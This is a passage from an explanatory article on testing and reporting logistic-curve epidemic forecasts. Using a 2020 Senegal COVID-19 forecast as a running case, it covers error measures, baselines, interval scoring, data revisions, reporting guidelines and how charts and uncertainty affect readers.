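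Persistence had the highest median error in this benchmark but beat several more complicated models in the US comparison, so how hard it is to beat depends on the data and the horizon. Panja and colleagues did not test any logistic growth curves, so their results do not show how these compare with the pretrained models. They also scored only central forecasts, not intervals. Much of the data was public before the pretrained models appeared, so the models may have been trained on some of it, which would make their forecasts look more accurate than they would be in a new outbreak.

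The idea behind the logistic curve, that growth must eventually slow, can still improve other forecasts. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, took forecasts from three standard statistical methods and multiplied each one by

exp(−θ × sum of the forecast values)

When θ is above zero, this factor shrinks as the forecast numbers grow, so the forecast cannot rise forever. The chosen θ was the value that would have most improved earlier forecasts.

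In tests on US hospital admissions for COVID-19 from October 2020 to September 2023, the adjustment reduced the average error by 8 to 13%, depending on the method, and by 19 to 23% during the large Omicron wave in early 2022. The reduction was 11 to 15% for forecasts four weeks ahead, but at most 6% for forecasts one week ahead, where one method became slightly worse. The adjustment also improved the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble, which combined forecasts from many research teams, by about 5% overall and 10% before and during peaks.

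The adjusted forecast does not need an estimate of the final size, as a fitted logistic curve does, but it has the same difficulty with a first wave. In a simulated epidemic with two waves, Gibson and colleagues found that the estimate of θ stayed at zero until growth began to slow, so the adjusted and unadjusted forecasts were identical until then. Using data on the slowing at the first peak, the method gave better forecasts of the second.

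## How should a logistic forecast be tested?

To test a logistic forecast, a forecaster chooses the quantity users need, hides the later data, fits the curve to the rest and compares its predictions with the hidden counts. The forecaster repeats this with many cutoff dates and scores each forecast horizon separately. The forecaster also scores a persistence baseline, which assumes that recent counts will continue, on the same days to see whether the curve predicts better. Finally, the forecaster checks how often the forecast intervals contain the reported counts and plots the errors in time order.

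*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) cites a review in which about a quarter of COVID-19 models were published without any evaluation of their performance.

### Which count to score

Daily counts matter for staffing. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) lists staffing among the decisions that forecasts can inform.

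Weekly counts are less noisy than daily counts and have no weekday cycle. With an average of 15 cases a day, Poisson noise is 26% of a daily count and 10% of a weekly one. Policy may also depend on weekly figures. In Germany, cases over seven days were the main criterion for tightening or relaxing control measures, according to *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*.

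Cumulative totals suit questions about the final burden of an outbreak, but a forecaster can score the final size only after the outbreak ends, and each outbreak gives just one result. The peak is hard to score for the same reason. For a new disease it is also unclear what counts as the peak, so *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) suggests forecasting the highest weekly count within a moving window.

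A forecaster who needs intervals for both weekly counts and totals has to calculate them separately. Adding up the upper limits for four weeks usually gives a limit that is too high for the four-week total, because counts are unlikely to reach their upper limits in all four weeks.

### Testing from many starting dates

Alhassan and colleagues tested their sewage forecasts by moving the forecast origin forward one week at a time and refitting every model at each step. Senegal's 184 days of data would have allowed a similar test. Starting with the first eight weeks and moving forward a week at a time gives 18 forecast origins, each with at least seven held-out days for scoring the forecast.

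Every choice, including the limits on K and any smoothing, can use only data from before the forecast. A centred seven-day average breaks this rule because its value for the last day of the fit uses counts from the next three days.

Testing a forecast from only one origin proves little, because the result depends on the stage of the outbreak. The earlier worked example (K = 10,000, r = 0.1 per day) shows this even without noise. The table gives the error of a persistence forecast six days ahead.

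| Forecast origin | Persistence forecast | Actual count six days later | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20, rising | 62 | 101 | −39% |
| Day 46, peak | 250 | 232 | +8% |
| Day 70, falling | 79 | 47 | +68% |

A model would have to beat a very good baseline if it were tested only on day 46, but a weak one if it were tested only on day 20 or day 70. Similarly, in Germany in autumn 2020, case numbers were flat for roughly half of a ten-week study, and almost no model clearly beat persistence more than a week or two ahead.

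A model can also do well on a single forecast by luck. Cramer and colleagues compared 28 models of US COVID-19 deaths, and each made the best forecast for some combinations of week, place and horizon. Someone who looked at only one forecast could therefore have found evidence for almost any of them. The ensemble had the best average score and ranked in the top half for more than 75% of its forecasts, but it came first less often than any other model.

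Even 18 origins do not provide 18 independent tests, because a curve that is too high one week will probably be too high the next, and forecasts from neighbouring origins may cover some of the same days. Bracher and colleagues note that the Diebold–Mariano test, the usual significance test for comparing two forecasters, has no widely accepted version for forecasts that depend on each other across places. The better remedy is to include more outbreaks, or at least the rise, peak and decline of one.

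Turning points matter most, but Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring only those can reward models that regularly predict dramatic changes, because it leaves out the weeks when those changes did not happen.

### Keeping the horizons apart

Forecast errors usually grow with the horizon. In Cramer and colleagues' comparison, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. An average over all horizons therefore depends mostly on the longest ones, and can hide the fact that a model is useful only for the first week.

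The problem is worse for totals, because the errors of successive weeks add up. In Poland, the persistence baseline's forecasts of new cases were off by an average of 28,164 in the first week and 52,890 in the second. Its average error in the cumulative total after two weeks was 80,765, almost exactly the sum of the two weekly errors.

### Absolute, percentage and scaled errors

The mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, whatever their direction:

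MAE = (1/n) × Σ|forecast − reported|

The mean absolute percentage error divides each miss by the reported count before averaging:

MAPE = (100%/n) × Σ|forecast − reported|/reported

Suppose an authority reports 12, 4 and 20 cases on three days, and three forecasters each predict the same number for every day.

| Forecast for each day | Mean absolute error | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.0 cases | 49% |
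| 12 | 5.3 cases | 80% |
| 15 | 6.3 cases | 108% |

The absolute error is lowest for a forecast of 12, which is both the average and the median of the three counts. The percentage error is lowest for a forecast of 4, the smallest count, because a given miss is a larger percentage of a smaller count. A forecaster who wanted a good percentage score would therefore deliberately predict too few cases. Similarly, Bracher and colleagues advise caution with this measure because the forecast that minimizes it is neither the mean nor the median and is hard to interpret.

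A percentage error is also hard to judge on its own. *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* (2022) argues that calling a 5% error good or a 70% error unacceptable is meaningless without knowing the scale of the counts and the best achievable error. If Poisson noise is the only source of error, even the best forecast misses by an average of about 20% at 15 cases a day but only 2.5% at 1,000, so an average error of 20% would be poor at the higher count.

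Dividing by the error of a baseline on the same days solves much of this problem, because the baseline faces the same noise:

relative MAE = MAE of the model/MAE of the baseline

A value below 1 means the model did better. If the forecast of 15 in the table came from a logistic curve and the forecast of 12 from persistence, the ratio would be 6.3/5.3, or 1.19, so the curve's error would be 19% larger. A related measure, the mean absolute scaled error, instead divides by the average error of persistence forecasts within the fitted data.

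Scaled errors can also fail when hardly any cases occur, because the baseline's error may be close to zero. Panja and colleagues left out the scaled error for some COVID-19 forecasts in Chile and Canada, and a percentage error for dengue in Malaysia, because long runs of zeros made the values unstable.

### The Senegal forecast against a baseline

When daily counts are noisy, a persistence baseline is safer if it repeats the average of the last several days instead of the last count. For Senegal, the six-day average of about 17 cases a day gives a forecast of 103 new cases for 20 to 25 September 2020. The table compares this baseline with the published logistic curve, a restarted curve that adds the published curve's predicted new cases to the last reported total, and an unrealistic forecast of no new cases.

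| Forecast | New cases, 20–25 September | Total on 25 September | Count on 25 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 72 | 3,697 | 15 |
| Logistic curve | 185 (+157%) | 3,993 (+8.0%) | 29 (+93%) |
| Restarted curve | 185 (+157%) | 3,810 (+3.1%) | 29 (+93%) |
| Six-day average | 103 (+43%) | 3,728 (+0.8%) | 17 (+14%) |
| No new cases | 0 (−100%) | 3,625 (−1.9%) | 0 (−100%) |

The curve's total was off by 296 cases, of which 183 were jump-off error and 113 came from the forecast period. Jump-off error arises because least squares fits the curve to the whole series as closely as possible and does not require it to pass through the last point. The German and Polish study suggests that this focus on overall fit may explain why some models did worse than simple extrapolation at short horizons.

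Restarting from the reported total removes the jump-off error and cuts the error in the total from 8.0% to 3.1%, but the predicted rise is still more than double the real one. Predicting no new cases would have given a smaller error of 1.9%, because 98% of the final figure was already known on 19 September.

Absolute errors avoid this problem. The restarted curve missed both the rise and the total by 113 cases, and the six-day average missed both by 31, so the curve's error was 3.6 times as large (113/31) on either measure. Without the restart, the ratio for the total would be 9.5 (296/31).

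This comparison is limited because it uses only one forecast origin. Senegal's counts were fairly steady in late September, which favours the persistence baseline, but that baseline would have done badly during the summer surge.

Whether a forecast appears to perform well also depends on the baseline. *Mind the Baseline* tested ten kinds of baseline on data from COVID-19 and influenza forecasting projects. The share of influenza models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on which one was used. A forecaster who chooses the baseline after seeing the results can therefore pick one that favors a preferred conclusion. The EPIFORGE 2020 guidelines, *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, advise comparing forecasts with a benchmark where possible and justifying the choice of benchmark.

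### Scoring the intervals

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the reported count. If 95% intervals contain 17 out of 20 counts, their coverage is 85%, which suggests that they are too narrow. But a small test is weak evidence of true coverage. Intervals with a true coverage of 95% would contain ten out of ten independent counts only 60% of the time, and intervals with a true coverage of 80% would contain at least nine of the ten 38% of the time.

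Good average coverage can also hide poor coverage during surges. Lopez and colleagues found that 95% intervals for US cases contained less than 50% of observed values while cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. Repeated failures like these led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to stop posting case forecasts in December 2021.

Coverage alone is not enough, because a forecaster can achieve it with uselessly wide intervals. The interval score therefore adds the width of an interval to a penalty for missing. For an interval from l to u that should contain the reported count y with probability 1 − α, it is

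IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval)

The distance is zero if y lies inside the interval. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so the penalty is 40 points for each case by which y falls outside the interval. For a 50% interval, the penalty is 4 points per case.

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K intervals, where K is now a number of intervals and not the final size, with the median forecast m:

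WIS = (½|y − m| + Σ (α/2) × IS)/(K + ½)

*EpiFlow* (2026) calls this score the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub used 11 intervals, but the next table uses only two. The table's median forecasts and reported count of 15 are for Senegal on 25 September, but its intervals are invented.

| Forecast | Median | 50% interval | 95% interval | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
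| Curve, no intervals | 29 | – | – | 14.0 |
| Curve, narrow intervals | 29 | 27–31 | 23–35 | 11.3 |
| Curve, wide intervals | 29 | 22–36 | 9–49 | 7.4 |
| Six-day average | 17 | 13–21 | 6–28 | 1.4 |

For the narrow intervals, the 50% interval scores 4 + 4 × 12 = 52 and the 95% interval scores 12 + 40 × 8 = 332. Multiplying these by 0.25 and 0.025 gives 13 and 8.3. Adding these to 7, which is half the error of the median, gives 28.3, and dividing by 2.5 gives 11.3. The wide intervals score better because they allow for more uncertainty. If the reported count had been 29, the narrow intervals would have scored better, at 0.5 against 1.8.

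A forecast without intervals has a WIS equal to its absolute error, as the first row shows. This lets a forecaster compare a logistic curve without intervals to models that provide them. The score is also "proper", meaning forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

Like the absolute error, the WIS depends on how far the forecast was from the outcome. The logarithmic score, an older alternative, uses only the forecast probability of the exact outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts for a day with 190 cases, one with a mean of 60 and the other with a mean of 80 but less spread. The first has the better logarithmic score because its wider spread gives 190 a slightly higher probability, but the second has the better WIS and would have led a hospital to prepare more beds.

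Cramer and colleagues compared models with a baseline by calculating a relative WIS. For each pair of models, they took the ratio of scores on the forecasts both had made, so that a team did not gain by skipping difficult weeks. Their ensemble had a relative WIS of 0.61, or 39% less error than the persistence baseline. In the German and Polish study, a missing forecast instead received the worst score any other team got for the same week.

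Forecasters now commonly combine these checks. For example, *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses absolute and squared errors for the central forecasts, the WIS and coverage for the intervals, and a baseline that repeats the last value.

### Plotting the errors in time order

Averages don't show the order in which errors occur. If a curve is 20 cases too low every day for a month and 20 too high every day for the next, its average signed error is zero and its mean absolute error is 20. Random misses of 20 in either direction would give the same two figures, but only the first pattern means that the curve reacts too slowly.

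A plot of forecast minus reported count by date, with a separate line for each horizon, shows whether the errors follow a pattern. In a logistic forecast, long runs on one side of zero point to a wrong shape or an outdated growth rate, while a pattern that repeats every seven days points to reporting. Cramer and colleagues found that models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling.

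Another test is where each reported count falls within its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are right, about a tenth of the counts should fall below the 10th percentile, another tenth between the 10th and 20th, and so on. Too many counts at both ends mean the intervals are too narrow, and too many at the low end mean the forecasts are too high.

### Scoring on a logarithmic scale

Epidemics grow by multiplication, so overestimating the growth rate produces a larger absolute error than underestimating it by the same amount. Suppose a forecaster misjudges the rate by 0.05 per day over two weeks. The forecast count will be about twice the real one if the estimate is too high and about half if it is too low. With 100 real cases, the errors are 101 and 50 cases.

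Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, propose taking logarithms of the forecasts and the reported counts before scoring them. For a single number, the error becomes

|ln(forecast) − ln(reported)|

Both forecasts in the example now have an error of 0.7, which is the error in the growth rate, 0.05, multiplied by 14 days. Small errors on this scale are close to percentage errors, but a forecast of twice the actual count has the same size of error as a forecast of half the actual count.

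Bosse and colleagues also argue that scoring forecasts on a logarithmic scale stops large outbreaks from dominating the average score. In forecasts for 32 European locations, they found that the ordinary WIS rose by about 80% each time the predicted number of cases doubled. On the logarithmic scale, the score hardly depended on the number of cases.

Scores on the ordinary scale heavily penalized models that kept predicting growth after a peak, when counts were high, while scores on the logarithmic scale gave more weight to missing the start of a new wave, when counts were low. Models mostly kept their order on any single forecast, but their average rankings changed noticeably. The ensemble of all the models ranked first on both scales.

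The choice between absolute and logarithmic error matters for logistic curves because their predicted counts fall towards zero after the peak. If a curve predicts 2 cases and a new wave brings 50, the absolute error is only 48, but the logarithmic error is as large as for a forecast of 200 when 5,000 cases occur.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Bosse and colleagues add 1 to every forecast and every count before taking logarithms. With this correction, the forecast of no new cases in Senegal has an error of ln(73/1), or 4.3, for the six-day rise, while the logistic curve has an error of ln(186/73), or 0.9. In absolute terms, the absurd forecast was better, because it missed by 72 cases and the curve missed by 113.

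The method becomes unreliable when counts are very small. If 1 is added to each count before taking the logarithm, a forecast of 3 on a day with no cases gets the same error as a forecast of 3,999 on a day with 999. Adding a larger number, such as 10, reduces this effect. Taking the logarithm of the WIS instead of the counts can reward overconfident forecasts.

A forecaster should apply the logarithm to new cases, not to the running total. The restarted Senegal curve has a logarithmic error of only 0.03 for the total, because the total includes 3,625 known cases, which again make the error in the other 72 look small.

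The right scale depends on the forecast's purpose. Bracher and colleagues argue that predicting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than predicting 2 when 4 occur, and this suits a hospital short of beds. The logarithmic score is more useful to a health department watching for the next wave. Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting scores on both scales, as *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* did for hospital admissions.

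### When the reported data change

Authorities revise their figures, so a forecaster has to decide which version to fit and which to score against. The fit should use the data as they stood on the day of the forecast, which is possible only if somebody saved a copy. Alhassan and colleagues used the series published in October 2024 for all their forecasts back to March 2022. They left later weeks out of each fit, but the data they did use may have included corrections made after the forecast date.

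The German and Polish study scored forecasts against cases counted by the date they reached the national authorities. Unlike counts by the date of symptom onset, these figures usually do not change afterwards, but forecasters have to predict reporting delays as well as infections.

A large correction to past case counts inflates one weekly count, but it raises every later running total. On 24 November 2020, Poland added 22,000 cases from previous weeks to its records. Two Polish teams allowed for this in their forecasts and the others did not. A forecast of the running total made before the correction stays wrong by 22,000 at all later horizons.

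A correction can also distort the baseline forecast. If a batch of late-reported cases arrives in the last week before a forecast, the persistence baseline repeats the inflated count, and almost any other model looks good by comparison. Cramer and colleagues found that their baseline's largest errors tended to follow such outliers, while most other models avoided large errors.

One solution is to leave out the affected weeks. Bosse and colleagues removed about 13% of the weekly case counts in their European data, most of them because the organizers had marked them as anomalies. Forecasters need to set the rule for excluding weeks before they see the scores, or they could remove their own worst misses. They can also score the forecasts with and without the doubtful weeks. When Cramer and colleagues did this, the ranking of their models hardly changed.

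## How should forecasters report the gap?

Forecasters should report new cases and the running total as separate forecasts, each with its own range and its own record of past errors. They should give a final size for the epidemic only if they also state the conditions it depends on, and often they should not give one.

### What "R² = 0.995" and "within 3%" suggest

In *Logistic growth model and modeling of factors for COVID-19 community case transmission*, Diouf and Ndiaye reported an R² of 0.995 and wrote that actual and forecast cases agreed within 3%. Both figures describe running totals on days that were part of the fit. They don't mean that the model is 99.5% accurate or that next week's cases will be within 3% of the forecast, though a reader could easily conclude both.

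A more informative report of the same forecast would be:

The curve fitted to data up to 19 September 2020 predicted 185 new community cases for 20 to 25 September. Senegal reported 72, so the forecast was 157% higher than the reported number. Repeating the average of the previous six days would have given 103 cases, or 43% too high.

This gives the target (new community cases over six days), the forecast origin, the horizon and the error of a simple baseline. It also gives the denominator, which matters because dividing the same miss by the predicted number would give 61% instead of 157%. It still lacks an interval for new cases and the errors of earlier forecasts, neither of which Diouf and Ndiaye published. Their margin of ± 130 cases applies only to the final size of the epidemic.

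Most of these details are in the 19-item EPIFORGE checklist, published in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*. Its organizers drafted 20 items and invited 69 modellers and users of models to judge them. The 46 who took part scored each item from 1 to 10 in three rounds by email. Items that averaged at least 8 were kept, and borderline ones were discussed at a meeting in January 2020.

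The checklist appeared a year after the Senegal forecast, so Diouf and Ndiaye could not have followed it. Comparing their paper with the checklist still shows what information a reader would need.

| EPIFORGE item | In the Senegal paper |
|---|---|
| Real-time or retrospective forecast | Not stated |
| Validation | One day, 25 September |
| Comparison with a benchmark | None |
| Horizon, with a reason for its length | Six days, no reason |
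| Uncertainty | Standard errors for K, r and A, but no intervals for cases |
| Plain-language summary, including uncertainty | An "optimistic estimate" that the pandemic will end soon |

A forecaster could complete the whole EPIFORGE checklist and still hide the gap between totals and daily counts. The checklist includes an item on defining and justifying the measure of accuracy, but the measure doesn't have to be based on new cases, so an R² for running totals could satisfy it. The guidelines are meant to standardize reporting, not to tell scientists how to forecast.

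### Three forecasts from one curve

A single logistic fit gives forecasts of next week's cases, the peak date and the final size. Reporting all three in one sentence makes them look equally reliable.

A forecaster can base the range for next week's cases on past errors. Suppose the forecaster has made test forecasts from 18 earlier dates and divided each reported weekly count by its forecast. If these ratios run from 0.6 to 1.5 and the new forecast is 100 cases, the range is 60 to 150. The next ratio has a 17 in 19 chance, or about 89%, of falling between the lowest and highest of the previous 18. A 95% range of this kind would need 39 test forecasts. The calculation assumes that the next error will be like the earlier ones, which may not be true when a new wave begins.

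While cases are rising, a probability is more useful than a peak date. For example, a forecaster could give a 60% chance that next week's count will be lower than this week's. The probability has to come from a model in which growth can continue, because daily counts always peak in a logistic model. Once counts have fallen for several weeks, the forecaster can name the worst week so far, which remains correct even if a larger wave comes later.

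The EPIFORGE guidelines distinguish forecasts, which predict what will happen, from "what if" projections, which depend on stated conditions. A fitted K is a projection of one wave's final size if people's behaviour, control measures and the virus stay much the same, and forecasters should label it that way. They should withhold it if daily counts have not clearly peaked, if each refit moves it by more than its stated error, or if another reasonable extrapolation gives a very different answer.

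That last problem was already visible in Senegal. The published figures imply that community cases averaged about 25 a day from 1 to 13 September and 17 a day from 14 to 19 September, a decline of roughly 4% a day. If that decline had continued, Senegal would have had about 400 more cases, for a total of about 4,000. The logistic curve implied about 1,450 more, for a total of about 5,100. The two totals differ by about eight times the published standard error of 130, which would have greatly understated the uncertainty even without a second wave.

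### The Senegal summary, rewritten

Diouf and Ndiaye's summary gave a final size of about 5,100 ± 130 cases and a peak on 12 August, and said that the epidemic seemed to be in its "ending stage". The data they had on 19 September 2020 support a different statement:

> Senegal reported 103 new community cases of COVID-19 from 14 to 19 September, or about 17 a day, down from about 25 a day earlier in September and 38 a day in July and August. If cases continue at the current pace, there will be about 100 more from 20 to 25 September, and probably between 50 and 150. Daily counts will vary widely. The worst week so far came in August, after Tabaski. Cases could rise again if people take fewer precautions, and it is too early to estimate the final total. These figures include only infections that the authorities have detected and could not easily trace to a source.

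The statement leaves out R² and the 3% because most readers would mistake them for measures of the forecast's accuracy. It also uses a recent average instead of the curve's prediction. The curve had just predicted twice as many new cases over six days as Senegal reported, so there was no good reason to use it for the next six.

The range of 50 to 150 comes from the last six daily counts, whose variance was 3.4 times what a Poisson distribution would give. This gives their total of 103 a standard deviation of about 19 cases. The next six-day total should vary by a similar amount, so the difference between the two has a standard deviation of about 26. Two standard deviations on either side of 103 give 50 to 156. The range is rough because six days are too few to measure the variance well and the calculation assumes a constant average. The reported number, 72, was inside the range, but one success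 is weak evidence that the method is reliable. With the full daily series, a forecaster could base the range on errors from earlier test forecasts instead.

The worst week replaces the peak date because the published date does not match the published parameters. The falling averages replace "ending stage", which is worded as a description of the present but is a prediction. The warning about precautions replaces the final size, and would have been useful because a second wave began in December.

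### Charts of totals and charts of new cases

People can be more or less worried by the same data depending on whether a chart shows cumulative totals or new counts. In *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022) tested this with 1,200 Californians in October 2020. Each person rated several COVID-19 risks from 1 to 7, looked at one chart of deaths in California, and rated the risks again. Charts of cumulative deaths raised the ratings by about a third of a point, while charts of weekly deaths had almost no effect on average.

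But weekly deaths were falling at the time, and a cumulative line can only rise or stay flat. Padilla and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in December with 1,350 people, when weekly deaths were rising in California and roughly flat in New York. This time the weekly chart for California raised perceived risk, but the one for New York did not. The steepness of the line seems to have mattered more than the type of count. The ratings have no correct answer, so the experiments cannot show which chart gave people a more accurate view of the risk.

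*Stocks, Flows, and Risk Response to Pandemic Data* (Reinholtz, Maglio and Spiller, 2021) also compared the two formats. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, people who saw daily new cases were more willing to take risks than people who saw totals, whether new cases were rising or falling. The review suggests that authorities might therefore prefer cumulative charts as a "nudge" towards caution. Cumulative charts would be a poor choice for a forecast, because the total keeps rising even when an outbreak is nearly over, and the smooth curve hides errors in the daily counts.

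Charts of new cases can mislead too. Harman, Weinhardt and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting time-series COVID data*, showed 551 young adults in the United States and Canada nine weeks of simulated data. New cases peaked in week 3, but active cases (people who had not yet recovered or died) peaked in week 4. More than 60% of the people who saw only new and resolved cases became less concerned between weeks 3 and 4. Giving the number of active cases, or plotting them on a separate graph, did not prevent this. Support for precautions held steady only when one graph showed new, resolved and active cases together, with a table of the numbers. Harman and colleagues treat active cases as the true measure of risk, which overstates the danger if people stop being infectious well before they count as recovered.

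The main chart for a logistic forecast should therefore show new cases, with the curve's daily counts drawn over the reported ones. The running total can go in a second panel. For Senegal, the curve would closely follow the data in a chart of totals but lie well above the last six counts in a chart of new cases.

### One line or several forecasts?

*Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations* (2021) found that 48 of 57 COVID-19 forecast charts showed some uncertainty. Of those 48, 29 used prediction intervals, 14 compared several models or scenarios, and 5 described the uncertainty in words.

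People tend to trust the simplest charts most, even when those charts lead them to poor predictions. *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which about 500 people looked at 16 charts of forecast COVID-19 deaths in the United States, made in November 2021. One chart had a single line, one had a 95% interval, and the others had between 2 and 15 forecasts. People trusted the interval and the single line most. Deaths fell by 32% over the next two weeks, but people were less likely to expect a fall when they looked at those two charts than at most of the others. Trust in the charts with several forecasts generally rose with the number of lines and levelled off at about six to nine. However, all the predictions concerned a single fall in deaths, so charts that happened to include optimistic forecasts had an advantage.

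The researchers then showed 800 other people the same interval with different labels. Average trust was 51 out of 100 with the 25% label, 53 with 50%, 70 with 95% and 67 with 99%. People noticed the label but did not adjust their trust in proportion, so a forecaster should explain an interval in words, for example as a range that should contain the real count nine times out of ten.

*Striking a Balance* (2024) is a broader test because it used forecasts from five different dates. Participants predicted deaths four weeks ahead and marked a range of possible outcomes on the chart. In the first experiment, with 695 people, those who saw only the average forecast marked ranges 43% narrower than those who saw all the forecasts, and their ranges contained the real outcome less often. People predicted best when they saw a chart with eight forecasts chosen to represent the spread of the full set,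 and they were also less surprised by the outcome. A second experiment with 389 people found both advantages again, although the improvement in accuracy was barely statistically significant.

Forecasters usually show a logistic forecast as a single line, a format that led to ranges that were too narrow. They could add logistic curves fitted to data up to different dates, a Gompertz curve and a persistence baseline. Several logistic curves alone would not be enough, because they all assume that the current wave is the last.

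### Does admitting uncertainty delay action?

Some scientists worry that governments will use uncertainty as a reason to wait. The issue came up in 2015, when *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, by King and colleagues, criticized overconfident Ebola forecasts. In a news article by Park, the mathematical biologist Ben Bolker imagined that officials given very uncertain forecasts might have said, "We didn't know enough to make it worth acting". Bolker still thought that forecasts with reliable statements of uncertainty would be better overall. In the same article, King said that attention to uncertainty helps people prepare for a range of likely scenarios.

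We can't know whether more cautious forecasts would have delayed help during the Ebola epidemic, but uncertainty alone is not a reason to wait. Suppose preparing extra hospital beds costs $1 million, and lacking them in a surge would cost $10 million. Preparing them is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of a surge is above 10%. For Spain in March 2020, Castro and colleagues' model could not predict how many cases there would be, but it gave a 74% chance that cases would keep growing under the existing measures, which was a strong argument for tighter ones.

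A bad-case figure can serve the same purpose. Officials at a government agency told Padilla and Fygenson's team that they needed worst-case scenarios for planning. But in the team's experiments, adding a worst-case line made people less likely to expect the fall in deaths that followed. A forecaster should say how likely the bad case is, so readers do not mistake it for the expected outcome.

Overconfidence can also delay action in the longer run. The EPIFORGE panel suggests that forecasters who fail to explain the limits of their forecasts may make officials and the public sceptical of forecasting in general.

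How to express uncertainty depends on the audience. Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, surveyed 143 people, most of whom had been involved in COVID-19 policy discussions. Explicit uncertainty increased confidence in a forecast for 72% of respondents in high-income countries, compared with 34% in lower-middle-income countries and 23% in low-income countries. The exact percentages are unreliable because the groups were small, with 13 people answering this question in low-income countries, and respondents were recruited largely through professional networks.

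Officials in the interviews often faced yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to order more tests, and wanted to know whether cases would cross a threshold. One said decision-makers tended to ask whether things would get twice as bad, get half as bad or stay about the same. A forecaster can answer such questions without hiding the uncertainty, for example by saying there is a one in ten chance that next week's cases will exceed the number laboratories can handle.
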